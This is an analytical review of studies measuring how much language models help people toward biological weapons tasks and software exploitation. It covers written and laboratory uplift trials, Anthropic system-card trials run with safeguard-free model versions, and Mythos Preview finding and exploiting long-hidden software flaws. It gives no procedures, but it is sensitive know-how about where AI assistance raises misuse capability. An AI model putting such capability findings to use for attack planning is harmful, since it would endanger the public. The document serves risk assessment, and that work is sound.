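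OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The experts used a research version that was less likely to refuse, so refusals are a less plausible explanation for the small gains here than in RAND's study. The result is weak evidence of a small effect and doesn't show that the model had no effect.

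### Novices on eight sets of tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. "In silico" means on a computer. Scale AI (a data company), SecureBio and two universities ran the trial. The novices were people who said they had little or no experience of complex biological experiments.

Ten of the participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. Over two months they worked through written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it, so each person served as their own comparison. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They did longer coding and problem-solving tasks, usually one each, with or without AI. There were eight sets of tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

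People in the AI condition could consult several leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare their answers. Earlier trials had mostly tested one model at a time, which is less like what a determined person would do.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, so novices with AI were right roughly three and a half times as often but still wrong more than 80% of the time.

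| Task | Internet only | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| One of the coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-form virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. The two groups' scores were statistically similar on the eighth, the long-form virology task. Both groups had received the key scientific paper for this task, so they had to interpret it but not find it. Zhang and colleagues think this left less for AI to help with. If they are right, much of the models' help on the other sets may have consisted of finding the right source. But the result for the virology task is hard to interpret, because the researchers accidentally left out a required part of the instructions to participants and some models refused to help.

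Participants recorded their best guess at regular intervals. Scores hardly changed over time for novices with only the internet, but rose on most sets of tasks for those with AI. This is some evidence that, at least over a few hours, AI does more than help people reach the same results sooner. An attacker without AI who had months to work might still catch up.

### Experts and models as comparisons

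Four of the sets had expert scores, and novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The experts scored higher on a test of molecular biology, with 32.5% against 25.3%.

The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison is weak evidence of how novices and experts would rank if both had models. SecureBio's explanation of the virology results also suggests that experts score low on these tests for reasons that have little to do with how well they do their jobs. The result does show that people without training can now reach expert scores on this kind of question with AI.

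On most of the tests, though, the best model alone scored higher than novices who used models. On the molecular biology test, the model scored 49.2% and the novices scored 25.3%. So the novices sometimes made the answers worse, by rejecting good ones or by asking in a way that produced bad ones. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended problems. However, the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early because a few participants had found the exact questions online, so leaked answers could explain part of the advantage.

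If models alone do better than novices with models, an uplift trial may understate the help available to someone who trusts the model. Trusting the model works on average when it is usually better than the user. It is riskier on a long route, where one wrong answer can ruin the attempt and the user can't tell which answer is wrong. Participants were overconfident with or without AI. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% without it.

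### What weakens the novice result

Only ten people did the written tests, which is a small sample to represent novices in general. Some participants in both cohorts had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which probably made them better than most people at using AI. Most of those who did the written tests were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to persist with hard questions when they had no AI.

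Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 about halfway through the trial, which changed the models available to participants. Only 11% of them used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. Participants also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. Every trial of this kind has the same problem, because there is no placebo for a chatbot.

Of the participants with AI, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards, which suggests that refusals rarely interfered with these tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly hindered misuse. But participants who mentioned no difficulty had not necessarily overcome a safeguard, and they were asking about test questions, many of which resemble ordinary biology. The result doesn't show how the models would have treated someone who openly asked for help with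 a weapon.

### Trained biologists and a written protocol

Trials with trained participants come mostly from one company. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a planning trial by Anthropic and none by six other developers. It evidently doesn't count OpenAI's study of GPT-4. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan, with or without access to a version of Claude that had no safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of criteria.

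Anthropic ran a more demanding trial for Claude Mythos Preview and described it in the model's 2026 system card, a developer's public report on a model's abilities and risks. Biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult, already published procedure. The task is therefore more relevant to known routes than most others, although nobody carried out the protocols.

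Graders marked each protocol out of 96 points and checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 28 participants wrote one protocol each, and Mythos Preview wrote another five by itself, for a total of 33. Six participants had only the internet, ten had the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, and 12 had Mythos Preview without safeguards.

| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures |
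| --- | --- | --- |
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than those with only the internet, but none of the protocols was complete. The best had two critical failures, and all but two participants' protocols had at least four.

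Because a single critical failure ruins a protocol, the average number of failures can fall a great deal before anyone succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that the 18 possible failures are equally likely and independent. An average of 6.6 failures then gives a 0.03% chance of a protocol with none, and an average of 4.3 gives 0.7%. Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider an average below 1.8 notable, and at 1.8 the chance would be 15%. The real failures are surely neither independent nor equally likely, but the pattern is the same as in the five-stage model. The average could improve steadily over several AI models with no apparent danger, and then complete protocols could appear quite suddenly.

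The table also shows that these trials are noisy. The group with Opus 4.6 did worse than an earlier group with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, though the newer model is unlikely to be less helpful. Each group had ten people, and the earlier one could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. The improvement with Mythos Preview may also be partly due to chance.

As in the trial with novices, people added little on average to what the model could do alone. The protocols that Mythos Preview wrote alone ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those written by biologists who used it. So even a doctorate in biology did not reliably help people catch the model's fatal mistakes in this specialised task.

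In a separate exercise in the same card, also called an uplift trial, ten trained biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. Outside experts judged that no plan both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed, and that the results were similar to those of earlier models. Anthropic doesn't describe a comparison group without AI, so the exercise tests whether the plans were good enough to cause alarm, not how much the model improved them.

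### Later system cards

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports two more planning trials. In one, each of five teams had a biologist, an operations specialist and someone skilled at using language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift, but every plan had critical gaps. In the other, seven chemists worked with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic says the model provided significant uplift. With groups this small, a rank-based test reaches the usual 5% significance level only if nearly every chemist with the model outperforms every chemist without it.

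A third exercise concerned Anthropic more, although its purpose was beneficial. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist pairs outperformed all the specialist pairs, which Anthropic took to mean that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But every pair had the model, so the exercise can't show how large that advantage would have been without it.

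When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, with two specialists and three generalists, the specialists did slightly better, but graders still couldn't reliably tell which submissions came from whom. The two results suggest that the model narrows the gap between generalists and specialists on this task, but there were too few teams to show whether it closes the gap.

These exercises rely on people's guesses about what would have happened without AI. Graders in June estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools. In September, seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. With a control group, researchers could measure the model's effect instead of relying on such guesses. People may also misjudge how much a model helps them. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it was most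 useful where they knew least, but one cautioned that they might simply be worse at spotting its errors there.

Feasibility is still the weak point in the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the latest in the series. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's commentary, quotes the card's statement that no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the submissions would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's overall judgment but complains that nobody knows what score would have changed it. He also doubts that the method would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

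Outside reviewers have made a related complaint about the September card. In a LessWrong post, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, they agree with Anthropic's conclusion but object that it depends on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts. Only three of those experts rated the model's help with chemistry. Two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third scored it zero. The reviewers also object that no outside organisation checked the assessment.

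A more basic limitation of the later cards, for known routes, is that most of the human trials since June have been about novel weapons or about whether a model can replace a rare specialist. Anthropic already treats its leading models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons, and applies safeguards accordingly. This policy is cautious, but it gives the company less reason to measure how much the models help.

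### From 2024 to 2026

The trials of 2024 found no significant effect, and several trials since have found one. Models improved a great deal in those two years, but they may not account for the whole difference, because the tasks and the participants' access to models also changed. The tasks went from attack plans and open questions to test questions with an answer key and a protocol with a list of fatal errors. A precise marking scheme makes a given improvement easier to detect. RAND's teams used models that refused some requests, while Anthropic's biologists used a version without safeguards, and the novices could switch between models from three companies.

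OpenAI found no significant effect when it compared groups of about 25 experts, whereas Anthropic found one with groups of 12 and six, so larger samples don't explain Anthropic's result. This suggests the effect was larger in Anthropic's later trial, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the task.

Graders in 2024 judged that the plans would fail, and graders in 2026 still found critical gaps in plans and protocols written by much better-equipped people. Models have become clearly more useful for written biology work, but these trials have not yet shown that they can help people without the relevant expertise produce a complete plan. The failures come from a few dozen participants who had days rather than months to work. Anthropic also acknowledges that it could not test in practice whether the designs from its June trials would work, so graders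 may have passed bad designs or failed good ones.

A trial could separate the effect of better models from that of easier tasks by giving old and new models to different groups at the same time, with the same task, the same graders and no refusals. The Mythos Preview trial did this on a small scale by including a group with Opus 4.6, but those two models were released close together. Adding a group with GPT-4 would show how much of the change since 2024 comes from the models.

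## Controlled trials in the laboratory

The biologists who wrote protocols with Claude Mythos Preview did not have to carry them out. Carrying out a protocol in a laboratory means doing the physical work, noticing when it fails and deciding what to change. Trials that test this are slow and expensive, so there have been very few. The largest took place in the summer of 2025, before Anthropic released the models used in its later planning trials.

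### 153 novices and five tasks

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial. It counted people as novices if they had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the techniques involved. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many knew some biology despite having little laboratory experience.

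An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The AI group could switch between leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. All the participants had four hours of training in using AI before they knew which group they were in.

Participants worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Safety officers watched them but gave no technical help. Each task had a goal but no instructions, so participants had to find a procedure themselves. They could try as often as they liked. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the criteria.

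Three of the tasks formed a core series that used low-risk materials to model how scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers' main question, registered in advance, was how many people would complete all three.

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
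| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with five in the group without AI. The AI group therefore did slightly worse on this main measure, but it did better on four of the five separate tasks. None of these differences was statistically significant. The result surprised many experts, including some surveyed by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

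### Why nine successes settle so little

The trial had only nine successes, so two more in the AI group would have put that group ahead. If AI made no difference, the AI group would have at least four of the nine successes about 76% of the time, which is the reported P value of 0.759. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

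The researchers chose the size of the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would complete the sequence without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer succeeded. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Five people completed the sequence without AI. For the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, at least 13 people with AI would have had to complete it, which is more than two and a half times the success rate without AI.

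Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and success at the core sequence 1.32 times as likely (0.69 to 2.35). AI therefore probably helped a little, but it may have had no effect and is unlikely to have tripled the chance of success.

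The researchers did this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it relies on the tasks having something in common. Most of the information probably comes from the easier tasks, which had many successes. If AI affects hard tasks differently from easy ones, the pooled estimate could be quite wrong for the hard ones.

The results also show the dependence between stages that the five-stage model ignores. Active Site explains the low completion rate as the product of the chances of success at each task. But participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus, so the success rates for the virus task already account for failures at growing cells. People who did well at the DNA task also tended to do well at the virus task. Multiplying the average success rates for these two tasks predicts that about four people in the trial would complete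 both, but nine did.

### Where AI seemed to help

The clearest difference was in growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, a statistically significant difference. However, this was one of several comparisons, and excluding people who dropped out makes random assignment less effective at preventing bias.

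More than half of the internet-only group also learned to grow cells, without AI or a teacher. The researchers had expected this to be much harder, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. This result may be more informative for the dispute over tacit knowledge than the comparison between the groups.

The AI group also got further through the tasks that people didn't finish. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps come in sequence and a small early lead can show up at every later step. In a statistical model that accounts for the order, the probability that AI helped is between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

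The trial ended after eight weeks, so its results don't show how much getting further without finishing matters. Someone who has passed the early steps might finish with another month's work, or might be stuck at a step where AI is no help.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, those with AI access came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. In the AI group, 40% never gave a model a picture of their work.

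If AI could stand in for general problem solving, we would expect participants' own reasoning ability to matter less when they used it. Without AI, people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells. This association was nearly as strong in the AI group, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. However, this is only one task, and the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference.

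Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain anything or combine the tasks into one project, which made the trial easier than real conditions. But they also could not ask anyone for help, study at home or continue after August, as they could in reality. The trial therefore measures how AI affects separate laboratory skills over two months, not whether a novice could complete a whole route.

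### Ten people at Los Alamos

An earlier pilot looks more favourable to AI but is far too small to be conclusive. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1. They had about three days to complete a common procedure with harmless bacteria.

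On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about a quarter of the time. Staff helped anyone who got stuck, so the results partly reflect that help. The paper's figures for the second attempt are inconsistent. One more person without AI succeeded, which would bring that group's total to two, but the paper gives it as three out of five.

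The pilot is more useful for what the researchers saw. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but people then complained that reading its long answers slowed the work down. Such problems don't appear in a written test, where a model never has to deal with the machine in front of the user.

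Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, since otherwise there is little room for AI to improve the results. But a task can also be too hard to reveal an effect. The core sequence in the larger trial was so hard that almost nobody completed it, with or without AI.

Their advice to split a procedure into separate segments seems better. Participants who fail one segment can still try the next, so researchers learn about the later segments from everyone. They also argue that such studies should stop aiming for statistical significance and concentrate on describing how people succeed and fail. That makes sense with ten participants, but a description doesn't measure how often AI changes the outcome, which any estimate of risk requires.

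### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The 2025 trial did not establish why the models helped so little. Better models might not change much if novices received good advice and failed to carry it out, but they could help novices with the same manual skill if the advice was wrong.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, supports the second explanation for part of the DNA task. The researchers reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from that task. Before the hands-on work, participants had to choose the right inputs and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

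The first analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who reached this point as choosing correctly, but many of the 56 had requested several inputs, only some of which were right. Because only 12 people went on to succeed, this count made lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks recorded which inputs people used.

| AI group in the DNA task | First analysis | Reanalysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
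| Started the trial | 77 | 77 |
| Reached the computer-based subtask | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right inputs | 56 | 33 |
| Also used the right method | not counted | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

The first analysis implied that 44 of the 48 people who reached the subtask and failed had failed at the bench. In the reanalysis, 31 of the 48 had already gone wrong in their choice of inputs or method, which leaves 17 who failed at the bench. This raises the success rate at the hands-on stage from 21% to as much as 41%.

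The transcripts showed that models often gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues had also reported frequent errors of this kind. So the trial partly measured how good mid-2025 models were at a computer task. This complicates a contrast that *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* draws between the large gains in the computer-based trial with novices and the small ones in the laboratory, because laboratory work also includes work on a computer.

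Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper figure, and there are reasons to agree. People who got the choice right may have been more careful or more capable than those who didn't, and so more likely to succeed at the next stage too. The reanalysis also classifies people by their last attempt, so someone who started with the right inputs, made a mistake at the bench and then switched to the wrong inputs would count as having failed on the computer.

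The table also covers only the AI group. People without AI had to make the same choice, and 18% of them completed the task, slightly more than in the AI group. To work out how much the bad advice lowered the AI group's completion rate, we would need to know how often people without AI chose wrongly and why.

### What better advice would change

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several consequential mistakes that models made in mid-2025. The newer models also handle badly written prompts much better, which matters because novices write many of them. The researchers infer from these improvements that a new trial could show greater uplift.

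This is the closest available test of the argument about known routes in physical work, because the task has stayed the same while the models have improved. But it tests only the models' advice. Nobody has tried the better advice in the laboratory, and the size of the effect there depends on things that can't be judged from the transcripts.

How much better advice would have helped depends on how skilled the 31 people who originally chose wrongly were at working by hand. Suppose a newer model had given all 60 people the right inputs and method, and all of them had followed its advice. If 41% had then succeeded by hand, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That is 32% of the AI group, nearly double the 18% without AI. But if the 31 were much clumsier and only 10% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 15 successes, or 19%, which is hardly different from the rate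 without AI.

Virus production also limited how much AI could have improved results on the core sequence. Only 14 people in the AI group produced the virus, so even if everyone in the group had passed the DNA task, at most 14 could have completed all three core tasks, provided nothing else changed. That would have been 18% of the group instead of 5%, just enough for a statistically significant difference from the group without AI, in which five people succeeded.

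Other things would probably change, though. Participants worked on several tasks at once, so time saved on one could go to another, and a better model might also give better advice on the other tasks. The true ceiling is therefore higher than 14, but nobody knows by how much.

Novices would also have to recognise and use the better advice, which those in the computer-based trial did not always manage. A model that gives useful answers to bad prompts reduces this problem, which is one reason to expect better models to help people more in practice.

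Repeating the trial with current models would therefore probably show more uplift on the DNA task, but the reanalysis gives no good estimate of how much more. A trial that randomly assigned novices to an old or a new model could measure the increase directly.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of such a trial in software. People had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot shows that the design is practical, but the figure doesn't carry over to a laboratory, because a programmer gets quick feedback and can let the model do much of the work.

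### Trials are slower than model releases

A person who helped run the 2025 trial described some lessons from it in a post for METR. The most important is that such trials can't keep up with how fast AI companies release new models. Four new leading models came out during this trial. Participants got GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days, so the results are mostly about older models.

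After the laboratory work ended, another six months passed before Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026. At the recent rate of improvement METR measured on software tasks, time horizons would have grown about threefold in those six months. The reanalysis came out almost nine months after the results were published.

Setting up the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. The METR post compares this with an estimated $400,000 for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another set of biology questions. A good written test is also expensive, and models may surpass the experts on it within months. The post concludes that finding people who can run a large trial well is a bigger barrier than money. Once a team has recruited the participants, adding a group that uses another model is fairly straightforward.

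The post proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year, with quick written tests for each new model in between. The trials would show how far the written tests can be trusted. The post also suggests that researchers could keep recruiting participants and give them each new model as it appears.

This plan assumes that a company can correct a mistake. If a trial finds that a model is more helpful than expected, the developer can tighten the safeguards on a model offered through its own service, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The post acknowledges this and says that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because reliable ones take months to develop.

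Even an outdated trial has some lasting value, because it shows how well novices do without AI. Experts disagreed widely about this before 2025. The estimate of about 7% for the core sequence now makes future results easier to interpret. The post gives the example of a trial that finds an uplift of 15 percentage points. A trial with groups of the same size and the same starting rate would detect an effect that large more than four times in five.

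### Newer evidence and the missing experts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has reported more positive results. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes its finding that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks", meaning physical experiments, if they can use a language model. According to Transformer, the institute also found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a virology procedure as those with only the internet, and that models were more helpful than experts with doctorates when an experiment went wrong.

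These findings come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, which covers two years of testing. They conflict less with the Active Site result than they seem to. The report says that some novices "can succeed", and in the Active Site trial four people with AI did complete the core sequence. To compare the two, we would need to know how many of the institute's novices failed, and how many would have succeeded without AI. The fivefold figure is for writing a protocol, and other trials have also found larger effects there than in physical work.

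A second large trial may soon give a better answer. MATS's *Active Site*, a page from a research training programme, says the nonprofit expects rich data from a new study of novices in 2026. It had apparently published no results by early December. Its researchers also want to combine the new data with the old to predict how participants would have done with a different model, and to build a computer simulation of a laboratory to test new models quickly. A simulation could shorten the delay considerably, but it would need regular checks against real trials because its data would come from people using older models.

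All of these studies are about novices, and there appears to be no published controlled trial of how much AI helps trained biologists in a laboratory. This gap is serious because a novice has to acquire many skills at once, while someone with some training may lack only a few, which AI might be enough to supply.

A trial of partly trained people would also be more informative. If 40% of them could complete a task without AI, a trial with groups the size of Active Site's would have about a 70% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, compared with 36% for novices on the core sequence. Biology students who have finished a laboratory course would be a good first group to test, and they are much easier to recruit than experienced virologists.

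Trials with experts are harder to design. The METR post points out that experts are difficult to recruit, that success is hard to define when the work is new, and that research with possible harmful uses needs closer supervision. Experts also vary widely in experience. Of two researchers with doctorates, one may have spent 20 years on the relevant technique and the other may never have used it, so in a small trial, chance could easily put the best people in the same group. Researchers could reduce this problem by having each expert do some tasks with AI and others without it, as novices did in the written part of the computer-based trial.

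For now, the evidence on experts comes mostly from how they use AI in their ordinary work. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. That fits the results for novices. It could also mean that experts already know most of what a model could tell them about their usual experiments. If so, AI might help them more with techniques they haven't tried.

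## Old software flaws and newer models

A laboratory trial takes months, but a test on software can finish overnight, and a program can often check the result. Researchers can also give an old model and a new one the same code to attack. If only the new model breaks in, the difference must come from the model, the way researchers used it, or luck, because the code hasn't changed.

Software is the clearest test of whether a known attack route can become feasible without the route itself changing. Intruders have broken into computers through software mistakes for decades, but finding a usable mistake in well-made software takes skill that few people have.

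### Why flaws survive for decades

A security flaw is a mistake that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner doesn't want. People often show that a flaw exists by making the program crash. Writing an exploit, which is software that uses the flaw to gain something such as control of the machine, is a separate step, and someone who can show that a flaw exists often can't write an exploit for it.

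People look for flaws by reading code and by fuzzing, feeding a program millions of randomly generated inputs and watching for crashes. Both methods can miss a mistake that matters only under a rare combination of conditions. Random inputs seldom produce that combination, and someone following what the code normally does has little reason to think of it. In famous programs, people have already found most of the easy flaws.

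*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw like this in FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service uses. The underlying mistake dates from 2003 and became a security flaw in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code. Although FFmpeg is one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world, the flaw went unnoticed for 16 years until Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model from the trial with laboratory protocols, found it.

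### What the model found and what it cost

The oldest flaw in this April account was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. An attacker could have used it to crash machines over a network. Developers have since fixed it. Carlini and colleagues also report finding flaws, many of them ten or twenty years old, in every major operating system and web browser.

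The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked the model to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a mistake might be and ran the program to check. It needed no further human help for almost all of the flaws it found. The researchers had used the same basic set-up with earlier models, so better tools probably don't explain why this one found more.

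The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. The cost of the whole search is therefore a better estimate of what an attacker would spend to find a flaw in one particular program.

Some of Anthropic's engineers, who had no formal security training, asked the model to find and exploit flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This is the most direct evidence for the argument about known routes, because the engineers lacked the skill that used to be the obstacle. But Carlini and colleagues don't say how many such requests failed, and engineers at an AI company aren't typical novices. In Goldstein and Sastry's framework, the anecdote is good evidence of plausibility but weak evidence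 of performance.

The model also found a flaw in a program that keeps different customers' systems apart on shared computers, but it couldn't produce a working exploit. The researchers think the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit too.

### How many of the finds are real

Ten days after Anthropic's announcement, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security, that the public had seen only "a highlight reel". They pointed out that Anthropic had not said how often the model reported flaws that weren't there. Other researchers had found that models which catch nearly every real flaw also report plausible ones in correct code. If a tool raises thousands of false alarms, experts still have to sort through them.

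Anthropic's figures from 22 May partly answer whether more capable AI makes known but impractical attack routes feasible. They cover 281 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and appear in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

| Stage of checking by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates from Mythos Preview | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
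| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 1,596 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 |
| Fixed | 97 |

The firms reviewed 1,900 of the possible flaws and judged about 91% to be real. Those 1,900 were probably not a random sample, and the other 21,119 may include many more false alarms. But even if only one in ten of the 21,119 were real, that would add about 2,100 flaws, more than the firms had confirmed.

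Fewer of the flaws matter in practice. In April, Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. But when independent scorers and the affected maintainers later rated 27 of the published flaws, they disagreed with the model on 14, nearly always because it had overstated the danger. The model had rated eight as critical, the highest grade, and they agreed with only one of those ratings. One likely reason is that severity depends on how people use a program and what access an attacker would already need, which are hard to tell from the code.

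False alarms and inflated ratings are a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. A maintainer has to read every report in case it is real, while an attacker may need only one flaw that leads to a working exploit and can ignore the rest. But a flaw that requires privileged access is of little use to an outsider, so the lower ratings do reflect a smaller danger.

Schneier and Lie also mention that a security company, Aisle, replicated many of the published findings with smaller, cheaper, public models. If so, part of the ability was already widely available, and Mythos Preview was less of a leap than it seemed. However, a flaw is easier to find again when the searcher knows which program has it and roughly where. A fair comparison would give the small models whole programs and count the flaws they found.

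### Remembering or reasoning

Carlini and colleagues prefer testing models on zero-days to testing them on known flaws, because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had described. When they asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known flaws in Linux, it sometimes referred to walkthroughs that other people had published.

A model that finds a zero-day may still be relying partly on patterns from its training data, because a flaw that is new in one program can closely resemble a well-documented flaw in another. Carlini and colleagues credit the model's "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs" as well as its intelligence and thoroughness. To tell how much that knowledge contributes, someone would have to train a model without accounts of similar flaws, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology, and see what it still found.

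Cryptography offers better evidence of reasoning. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working largely by itself for about 60 hours, had found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without noticing it (Birch, 2026, *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*). Recovering a secret key from HAWK's smallest test version had seemed to take about 2⁶⁴ operations, but the new method takes about 2³⁸, or 67 million times fewer. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK from the American standards body's selection process. No published solution existed for the model to reproduce, though it surely drew on published mathematics.

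This distinction matters less for the argument about known routes. Carlini and colleagues note that most people who exploit flaws also reuse familiar kinds of flaw and familiar techniques. A model that only recognised old patterns in new places could still do much of what those people do.

Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find or exploit software flaws. The company says the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If that is right, leaving accounts of old flaws out of the training data would not remove the ability, and the same improvements also make the model better at repairing software.

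### The Firefox comparison

In Anthropic's best-known comparison of two models, both tried to exploit the same 50 known flaws in the part of the Firefox 147 browser that runs code from web pages. Each model had five attempts per flaw, or 250 trials. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 trials, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, did so in two.

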